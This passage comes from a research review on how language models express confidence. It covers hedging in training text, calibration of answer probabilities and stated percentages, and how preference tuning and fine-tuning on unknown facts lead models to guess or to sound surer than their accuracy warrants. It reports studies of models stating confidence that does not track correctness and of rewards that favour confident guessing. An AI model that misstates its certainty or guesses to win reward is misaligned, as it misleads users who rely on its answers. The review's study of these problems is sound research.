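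A more recent experiment found the opposite order. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, gave models sets of statements that differed only in the answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran". The statement to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. They then inserted markers into every statement in a set and measured the change in accuracy, averaged over 35 models with up to 12 billion parameters:

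| Inserted wording | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "certainly" | −1.4 |
| "possibly" | −2.7 |
| "I'm 100% confident that" | −3.6 |
| "I'm 0% confident that" | −5.6 |

Here, expressions of doubt did more harm than expressions of certainty. One plausible reason is that the two tests resemble different kinds of text. A question followed by "I'm certain it's" looks like a forum, where the speaker may be the person who needs help. A statement that someone "certainly died in Afghanistan" looks more like an encyclopedia or a history book, where nobody is asking a question, while "possibly died in" suggests a disputed record. The tests also use different words, and "certainly" doesn't presuppose that a statement is true as "realize" does. The 2023 result doesn't show that confident wording makes models less accurate in general. In the newer experiment, the markers' effect on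 calibration varied from model to model.

In both experiments, the model was given the marker and chose the answer, whereas a user wants the model to choose the marker. Zhou and her colleagues also tested this by giving GPT-3 about 50 worked examples in its prompt, with a hedge added wherever the model's own probability for the correct answer was below one half. On 100 new questions, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. When they taught it to add expressions of certainty in the same way, it was about as accurate with them (80%) as without (79%). So GPT-3 could learn to hedge somewhat informatively, but only from labels based on its own probabilities, which forum posts don't contain.

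### Percentages in ordinary text

Numbers in ordinary text are seldom careful reports of confidence, even though they look less vague than words. People round to multiples of five or ten when precision is unnecessary and when they don't know the exact value, according to the research in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. A stated "65%" is therefore usually approximate. The review also includes counts of numbers in four kinds of text. "100" was exceptionally common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, and "50" was far more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

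Zhou and colleagues found similar concentrations in the Pile, with peaks at 50%, 95% and 100%. Many of these numbers come from computer code, product descriptions such as "100% organic", and the statistical term "95% confidence interval", and don't express how sure a writer is. Even in sentences about certainty, "100%" often expresses doubt. Of 100 uses from Stack Exchange posts, excluding code, 44 were negated. Half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three of the 100 claimed complete certainty.

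This may be why GPT-3 did worse after "100%" than after slightly lower numbers. When Zhou's group inserted phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's", accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90%. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the model gave the right answer a lower probability after a phrase with 100% than after the same phrase with 90%. The percentages were also far from calibrated, as GPT-3 answered 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly after "I'm 90% sure it's". Human rounding habits may also help explain why finished models favour a few round percentages when asked how sure they are.

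### Tracing a stated confidence to its training documents

Word counts describe a whole collection of text, but they don't identify the documents that shaped a particular reply. In January 2026, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find them. They wanted to know whether a model's stated confidence owes more to documents about the subject of the question or to documents that merely talk about confidence. They worked mainly with OLMo models, whose developers publish the training text, and their method has four steps:

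1. Ask the model a question, then ask for the probability, between 0 and 1, that its answer is correct.
2. Search the training text for the ten documents that best match the words of the question and answer, and for the ten that best match the words of the confidence request and the model's reply to it.
3. Estimate each document's influence on the exchange.
4. Compare every document in the first group with every document in the second, 100 pairs in all, and count which of the two has more influence.

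The third step uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how training on that text would change the model. If two texts have gradients that point the same way, a small amount of training on one should also make the other more probable. Writing g(d) for the gradient on document d, and g(x) for the gradient on the whole exchange including the stated confidence, the influence is the cosine of the angle between them:

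influence(d) = g(d) · g(x) / (|g(d)| |g(x)|)

The final measure is the ratio of pairs won by the subject documents to pairs won by the confidence documents. A ratio above 1 means the subject matters more. The group used 4,817 questions from five sets and searched the pretraining text and the later training data separately.

| Model | Pretraining text | Later training data | Both | Pairs won by subject documents (both) |
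|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that language models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Only OLMo2-13B fits that description. In the other two models, subject documents won more often than confidence documents, and neither type won by a wide margin in any of the three. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of style, but one larger model can't establish a trend with size.

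Other summaries of the same influence scores lead to different conclusions. In OLMo2-13B, the subject documents had a higher average influence than the confidence documents, although the ratio indicates the opposite. In OLMo-7B, the ratio is above 1, yet the most influential document for more than half of the questions was a confidence document from pretraining.

When the group left the stated confidence out of the exchange and recalculated, the ratios were 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17, almost the same as before. The group presents this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio can reveal little about why a model stated 90% and not 60%. The ratio may mostly reflect which documents resemble the rest of the exchange, which contains the question, the answer and the request for a probability.

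A model could have a high ratio and still be imitating the writers it learned from. If it hedges about obscure bridges because the people who wrote about them hedged, it is drawing on documents about bridges. Its confidence would be well grounded in the subject by this measure, but it would still be the writers' confidence. The ratio distinguishes between borrowing from relevant and irrelevant text, and a model that reported on its own knowledge could have a high or low ratio.

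The method has practical limits, most of which Xia and colleagues acknowledge. Searching by shared words misses documents that make the same point in different words and returns others that share only a keyword. The choice of ten documents per group is arbitrary, and the split between groups is rough, because a single document can influence a model through both its subject and its language about confidence. For pretraining text, they used a single index of the Dolma v1.7 collection for two generations of OLMo models, so some retrieved documents may never have been in a given model's training text. Gradient similarity takes little computation but is noisy, and influence estimates of this kind sometimes poorly predict what happens when developers retrain a model without a document. Kandpal and colleagues retrained models this way to study factual knowledge, but Xia and colleagues did not do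 so to study confidence.

### From word counts to a model's replies

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* examined four public datasets used to fine-tune models to act as assistants. In all but one, Tülu 3, markers that raise confidence outnumbered those that lower it. The count is rough because the list of confidence-raising markers includes "will", "have to", "fact" and "evidence", which often express no degree of confidence, and because neutral or ambiguous markers were the largest category in three of the four datasets.

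The review also compared how often markers appear in human text with how often six commercial models use them. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.33 and 0.53, so markers that are common in human text tend to be common in the models' replies. But nobody outside the companies knows whether these texts were in the training data, and any two bodies of ordinary English would agree somewhat, since "may" is more common than "purportedly" almost everywhere.

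A role-playing test in the same review gives more direct evidence that models have learned social reasons for hedging. The six models answered the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, with instructions that let them express confidence in words, as a percentage or not at all. In a neutral setting, most models used either words or percentages, or expressed no confidence level. As a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers, even though the questions were no harder. However, a model that plays a deferential citizen on request may not follow the same conventions when it answers an ordinary user.

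A model's wording also depends on training after pretraining, which counts of pretraining text can't capture. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) raises the possibility that this later training strengthens overconfident wording, and proposes testing this by comparing versions of a model saved at different stages.

Researchers also cannot tell from counts of training text whether a model's hedges help predict its errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A model could produce that difference by copying human wording, as with the famous and obscure bridges, or by reporting its own uncertainty. To find out which, researchers have to compare what a model writes with the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

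## How the stated confidence of finished models compares with their answer probabilities

If a model copies its hedges and percentages from writers, these should match its answer probabilities only where the writers were unsure about the same things as the model. The answer probabilities should be better calibrated than the hedges and percentages, because pretraining corrects those probabilities directly.

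### Why log loss calibrates answers but not wording

Kalai and colleagues explain the calibration of base models by asking whether a simple change to the model could lower its loss. Take any set A of possible replies. Let P(A) be the share of writers' replies that fall in the set, and q(A) the probability the model gives to it. Now multiply the model's probability for every reply in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one again. The average loss changes by

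−P(A) log s + log(1 − q(A) + s · q(A))

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is q(A) − P(A). If the two shares differ, a slightly larger or smaller s lowers the loss, so an easy improvement is still available. A well-trained base model should have none left, so q(A) should be close to P(A).

Kalai and his co-authors apply this to the set of replies whose probability exceeds some threshold. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* develops a related argument for answers grouped by meaning. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a group of questions, but writers gave that answer only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would lower the loss, so pretraining should close the gap. Where the writers are right, the answer probabilities then match the model's accuracy. The paper predicts an exception for questions about popular misconceptions,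 because many people write the wrong answer.

The same calculation gives a different result for hedges. If A is the set of replies that contain a hedge, the slope is zero once the model hedges as often as the writers do, so more training would not have corrected the hedges in the example of the hundred bridges. This also applies to how often a model writes "80%". Training corrects the answers because the writers' text contains the right year, but that text has no information about how likely this model is to know it.

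A base model can give wrong answers even if the writers it learns from always either give the correct answer or write "I don't know". Kalai's group proved that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate in this setting is, apart from some small terms, at least the share of training examples whose question is answered only once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time.

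The experiments in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* support the part of the theory about answers. They cover more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of reply, with 50 sampled answers per question. Nearly all base models that replied with a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated than the rest.

The theory requires that a model can anticipate its answer before it starts writing, which it cannot do when it reasons step by step. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, although many of the 50 samples gave a different answer. The share of samples that agree is therefore a less reliable measure of confidence for models that reason at length. The paper does not cover stated confidence.

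### Percentages and hedges in finished models

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, to answer questions and state their confidence. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was much lower. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence.

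Recent reasoning models still mostly state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was concentrated at high values for wrong answers too.

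Imitation explains the multiples of five better than it explains the high values. People round this way, but percentages in the Pile also peak at 50%, which these models rarely give.

A model that states only a narrow range of percentages could still rank its answers correctly, for example by giving 95% to likely answers and 85% to doubtful ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues tested four older chat and instruction models for this kind of agreement in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024). They asked each model to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answer, and compared the word with the average log probability of the answer's tokens. On questions that people had typed into Google, the rank correlation was between 0.22 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they sorted the questions by token probability and averaged them within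 ten groups, the correlation rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. So the two kinds of confidence followed the same broad trend but often differed on individual answers.

Ni and colleagues also asked about celebrities' families in two directions. The parent of a celebrity is usually easier to name than the celebrity child of an obscure parent. Their published figures for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) imply the following:

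| | Name the celebrity's parent | Name the parent's child |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that were correct | 57.8% | 13.2% |
| Answers marked "uncertain" | 22.9% | 56.3% |
| Correct when marked "certain" | 62.8% | 28.5% |
| Correct when marked "uncertain" | 40.8% | 1.3% |

ChatGPT was "uncertain" more often on the harder type of question, as a model that copied people's doubts would be. Within each type, it was also "uncertain" more often when its answer was wrong, which looks more like a report on its own knowledge. But some celebrities are more famous than others, so a model could also produce this pattern by copying people's doubts about each celebrity. ChatGPT was far too confident about the harder questions, where more than 70% of its "certain" answers were wrong.

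A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings, for example saying "perhaps" when its confidence is high and "likely" when it is low. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and used the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence in it. Averaging this confidence over all sentences with "perhaps" gives the level the model associates with that word.

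These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions. For GPT-5, the average from one part of a set differed from the internal confidence of sentences in another part by 0.11, and from that of sentences in a different set by 0.26. Different markers also had similar averages. Within a set, the standard deviation of the markers' averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, even though the internal confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

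The order of the markers seemed more consistent, with a correlation between question sets of at least 0.68 in most models. Much of this consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In most of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is informative, but the choice between "perhaps" and "likely" adds little information.

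Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling models that they had privileged access to their own uncertainty. The markers' averages moved closer together; in Llama 3.1 8B, their spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompt did not make the models differentiate their wording any better.

### Three ways to express the same doubt

In these tests, a model may be wrong about what it knows. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, avoided this problem by using short stories that contain all the relevant information. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one. They gave Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, 150 stories that settled the question and 300 that did not.

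The model was consistently certain when the story settled the question. When it did not, the share of replies that wrongly expressed certainty depended on the form of the reply:

| Form of reply | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| A sentence that could use "is" or "might be" | 14% |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 27% |
| A confidence score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

Only a score of 5 counted as certain, so a 4 would have been acceptable. The request for a score may have confused the model because it referred to confidence in "the answer" without first having the model give one. But if the model were expressing a single internal estimate in either words or numbers, its stated confidence should not differ this much between the two.

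The researchers then searched the model for features, patterns of internal activity that they could strengthen or suppress, and found 20 linked to expressions of uncertainty. When they suppressed these in stories where the model had correctly written "might" or "could", its success fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 features most linked to certainty had no effect on correct statements of certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features has to override it.

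Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but it changed only one of 241 wrong scores of 5. The verbal hedges and refusals therefore depend partly on the same features, which have little effect on the numerical score. This result comes from one small model, and it doesn't show whether pretraining or later training made certainty the default.

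### Overconfidence from later training

The finished models in these studies had further training after pretraining, and this post-training could have made them overconfident without any copying from web pages. It certainly affects answer probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several families of models on 22,267 factual questions. The base versions made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. Post-training raised the calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.018 to 0.262.

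The training method seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a preference-tuning method. The DPO version was less well calibrated than the other two models. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, and DPO does not.

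As a result, answer probability is a less reliable standard for finished models than for base models. Suppose a finished model gives each of a set of answers a probability of 95%, states 95% confidence in each, and gets 70% of them right. Its stated confidence matches its probabilities, but both are 25 percentage points too high.

Preference training could also change a model's wording directly if the people who judge replies dislike hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four collections of such judgments in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators appear to have favoured plain statements over those with hedges or expressions of certainty.

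These differences are small, and the analysis did not control for whether the hedged texts were worse in other ways. The differences were much larger in the scores of a reward model trained on these collections. When Zhou's team tested it with questions about capital cities and 30 common phrasings, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would push a model to leave out expressions of doubt.

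Readers treat an answer without a hedge much like one that claims certainty. Zhou and her co-authors showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers beginning "I'm certain it's", and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers.

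Developers also have a reason of their own to discourage "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai's group reviewed, nine give it no credit, and the tenth may give it less than a fair answer containing a false statement. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, which still beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and his co-authors propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

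p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

This kind of scoring can explain why models guess, but it explains less about how they phrase their guesses. A grader that checks only the year gives "Probably 1911" and "1911" the same mark. The benchmarks discourage refusals but not hedged answers, whereas the annotators also prefer answers without the word "probably".

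### Telling copied wording from rewarded wording

Copying and reward lead to different predictions about base models, which have had no preference training. If models copy their wording from writers, a base model's stated confidence should already fail to follow its answer probabilities. If reward is the whole cause, stated confidence should follow those probabilities reasonably well before preference training and less well as that training proceeds.

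A reward for sounding sure should also raise a model's stated confidence on every subject, including those where writers are hesitant. A model that copied writers' wording would instead keep the beginners' doubts from the mushroom forum, even if it could identify the mushrooms.

Training experiments would be more decisive. Developers could train two copies of one base model on the same questions, using annotators who prefer hedged answers for one copy and annotators who prefer plain answers for the other. They could also vary how often hedges appear in the pretraining text while keeping later training the same. If the finished models' wording matched the annotators' preferences in the first experiment and didn't change in the second, reward would be the better explanation.

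Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared hedging in base and finished versions of the same models. They used three GPT-3 models, which they treat as the base, supervised and preference-trained stages, and LLaMA 2 models before and after both kinds of further training. The GPT-3 base and supervised models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the preference-trained model used more expressions of certainty. The base LLaMA 2 models also favoured hedges, but their finished versions did not. This is good evidence that reward changes the balance between hedges and expressions of certainty. The comparison does not show whether the base models hedged on the answers they were likely to get wrong.

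### Stated percentages before and after post-training

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA. Each model chose the answer to which it gave the highest probability, then stated the probability that this answer was correct. Stated confidence was higher after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show a further pattern:

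| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: accuracy | 82.2% | 64.1% | 70.8% |
| Base: average stated confidence | 49.2% | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Tuned: accuracy | 82.2% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| Tuned: average stated confidence | 90.4% | 91.8% | 91.1% |

The base model was about 18 percentage points more accurate on ARC-Easy than on MMLU, but its average stated confidence differed by only one point. Tuning raised that average from just under 50% to just over 90%, but stated confidence remained just as insensitive to question difficulty. Base Qwen2.5-7B stated its lowest confidence, 27%, on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was highest, at 85%. The order was the same for the tuned version. In these models, later training raised stated confidence, which had already failed to track accuracy before that training.

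The base models' answer probabilities were better calibrated than their stated percentages in all nine cases, by 2 to 58 percentage points. Tuning worsened the calibration of the answer probabilities in every case. It improved the calibration of stated confidence in six of the nine, mostly because some base models were underconfident. For Llama on ARC-Easy, tuning raised stated confidence from 49% to 90%, which happened to be closer to the accuracy of 82%, so the calibration error fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points.

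*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that post-training made stated percentages less calibrated in all six models tested. Sanz-Guerrero's team asked for a confidence in each of the four options of an MMLU question. Three of those options are always wrong, so a general rise in confidence increases the error. Proskurina's team, by contrast, asked only about the chosen answer, which was usually right.

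They also measured confidence in a second way. They asked whether a proposed answer was true and recorded the probability that the model gave to the word "true". The calibration errors for both measures were as follows, with the finished models tested in their usual chat format:

| Model | Base: probability of "true" | Base: stated percentage | Finished: probability of "true" | Finished: stated percentage |
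|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Four of the finished models had an error of at least 0.65. A model that stated 90% for every option would have an error of 0.65, since a quarter of the options are correct.

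In every base model, the probability of "true" was better calibrated than the stated percentage, although both concern the same proposed answers. The calculation with the set A suggests that this is because writers who judge statements tend to write "true" after the ones that are true, so log loss can correct the model's probability against their judgments. Nothing similar ties a written "80%" to the model's own chance of being right.

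A finished model's stated confidence can also depend on who is said to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero's team presented the same answer as the model's own rather than the user's, the model's stated percentage was 18 points higher on average. If stated confidence were based only on whether the answer was correct, it would not depend on who gave it. Training on text in which speakers defend their answers could produce this effect, as could a reward for sounding sure.

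*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) fitted simple linear predictors to the internal activity of base models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one predictor estimated how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another estimated the confidence it would state. Both worked, but they relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activity (cosine similarity below 0.04). Even before any post-training, the model apparently had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence largely did not reflect. The similarity depends on the method, however. When Miao and Ungar compared average activity for high and low values of each quantity, it was as high as 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 if it also solved the problem.

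Adding a fixed pattern to a base model's activity could raise or lower its stated confidence. The same pattern worked in the finished version of Llama 3.1 8B, moving its stated confidence from the usual 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. Post-training therefore seems to adjust a mechanism that formed during pretraining.

These comparisons are evidence against reward as the only cause, but they don't prove that base models copied their percentages from people. Base models are poor at following instructions, and one that writes "50%" after every answer may just be filling in an unfamiliar format. None of these studies varied the writers' confidence to test whether the model's confidence changed with it. The comparisons of stated percentages also leave out the stages between the base model and the finished one, so part of the rise from about 50% to 90% could come from supervised fine-tuning on confident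 answers that someone else supplied.

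## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

Paid annotators often write the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and they can look things up. Asked when a small Norwegian bridge opened, an annotator finds the construction records online and correctly writes "It opened in 1911." But the annotator can't see whether the model had already learned that date, and this may affect what the model learns from the answer.

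### How a correct answer can teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this problem in an April 2023 talk, which UC Berkeley released as the Berkeley Talks podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology site The Decoder, he pictured a language model as holding a kind of graph of facts from its training data, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into replies. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report a fact it has. If the graph doesn't contain the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model to answer "Solo" teaches it to produce a film title when it doesn't know the answer.

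Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. It applies only to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. When the model lacks the fact, training it on the correct answer can have two results. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, and so learn to make up answers.

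Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already made the same argument about extra information for imitation in general. In fine-tuning, the extra information is whatever the annotator knew or looked up.

Conversely, if an annotator writes "I don't know" when the model does know the answer, training teaches the model to withhold it. According to The Decoder's report, training on wrong answers can also have this effect.

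Schulman expected the same problem when the answers come from another model. Alpaca, a popular method at the time, fine-tuned a small open model on text from a larger OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but would also make things up more often, because it has fewer facts to draw on. Goldberg added that the small model might copy the larger model's refusals on questions it could have answered itself.

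Both saw reinforcement learning as the remedy. Supervised examples can show a model how to express doubt or admit a mistake, but not when to do so, because nobody knows which facts the model knows. In reinforcement learning the model gives its own answers, and made-up ones usually score badly. Goldberg noted that a model that never writes "I don't know" never gets a reward for it, so he suggested starting with some supervised examples of refusals. He warned that the model might then refuse too often.

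### The same questions with different labels

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model learns from questions it can't answer. They gave the pretrained Llama 2 7B questions from TriviaQA, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and sampled 12 answers to each. They counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the answers were wrong. Then they fine-tuned three copies of the model on differently labelled data:

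| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Replies as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often "I don't know" appeared |

The last two datasets contained the same number of refusals, so practice at writing "I don't know" can't explain the difference. Random refusals resemble the hedges in the hundred bridges example, where the writers' doubts had nothing to do with what the model knew. The useful labels came from Llama 2's right and wrong answers, which an annotator working alone would not have had.

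Kang and colleagues explain the results with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". The model can't tell which answer belongs to which unfamiliar question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions look like as a group. The best it can do is

P_unf = arg min_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training questions, sᵢ is the label for question i and L is the training loss. P is a single distribution over replies that has to serve for all of these questions. With log loss, the best P gives each reply its share of the labels. If every unfamiliar question has the label "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know". If every one has a true answer, the blind guess is a spread of plausible answers, and the model draws from it whenever it meets an unfamiliar question.

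Kang's team demonstrated the blind guess with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They arranged the fine-tuning data so that the correct letter was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, while the familiar questions used all four letters equally. On the unfamiliar questions, giving B and C a probability of one half each gives a log loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over all four letters. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

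The trivia experiment had no copy of the model trained only on the familiar questions. Such a copy would never have seen "I don't know" either, and would presumably have answered everything too. The comparison therefore shows that the labels on unfamiliar questions determine what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but not that training on true answers to those questions makes it guess more than leaving the questions out would.

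### When answering is worth the risk

Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, using two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 under one scheme and 0 under the other. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining also loses 3 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, so the model should always guess. When abstaining scores 0, answering is better only if its expected score, 5p − 3, is positive, so p must be above 60%.

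| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering |
|---|---|
| 5% (one of 20 possible years) | −2.75 |
| 25% (a random choice of four options) | −1.75 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.50 |

More generally, if a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns c, a model should answer when its probability p of being right is greater than (b + c)/(a + b). Dividing the second scheme's rewards by two gives +1 for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, the same as in the scoring rule of Kalai's group with a threshold of 60%.

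As the arithmetic predicts, the trained models that lost points for abstaining guessed more as questions became less familiar, while those that did not lose points abstained more. Kang's team had first used supervised fine-tuning to make the trivia model write "I don't know" 40% of the time, so there were refusals to reward from the start.

Like the benchmarks that Kalai's group reviewed, these rewards take no account of how a model words its answer.

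Reinforcement learning also needs something to check the answers. Checking every fact in biographies and plot summaries during training was too slow and expensive, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to estimate the score, but these have gaps in their knowledge too. When they trained a reward model built on Llama 2 with responses from GPT-3.5, which included correct claims the reward model could not verify, it learned to overestimate the scores of unfamiliar responses. A reward model trained on Llama 2's own responses, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not overestimate the scores.

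With the GPT-3.5-trained reward model, 53% of the facts in the final model's biographies and 54% of those in its plots were true. With the other reward model, the figures were 64% and 80%. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 47% for biographies and 45% for plots. Schulman's concern about learning from another model's output therefore also applies to the models that score answers.

### What new facts do to old ones

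A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected that Goldberg assumes the model's knowledge is fixed. If fine-tuning can change every parameter, training on "Solo" may teach the model the name of the film, much as pretraining would have. Kang's experiments don't settle this, because they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first estimated what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, knew by collecting 170 answers to each question. For each of ten prompts with different worked examples, they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and measured accuracy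 on other questions twice, first when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy at the early stop | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
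| Never right (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model did learn the new facts, and after 50 passes it reproduced all of its training answers, as the objection would predict. But it learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them it became less accurate on other facts. On test questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, the accuracy of the copy trained on unknown facts fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes.

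The timing matters in practice. In mixed datasets, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones by the early stop. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, datasets with unknown examples did worse than the same datasets without them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern across datasets and training times with a linear fit:

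accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the dataset. The fit explains 86% of the variation. The damage also extended to kinds of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, where the coefficient for unknown examples was smaller (−3.0). For instance, learning where some places are located made the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman's team took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers its knowledge didn't support.

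They also took a dataset in which the model did not know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on this dataset answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, the relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones. After 50 passes through the training data, the relabelled model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered.

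### A habit of guessing or damaged facts

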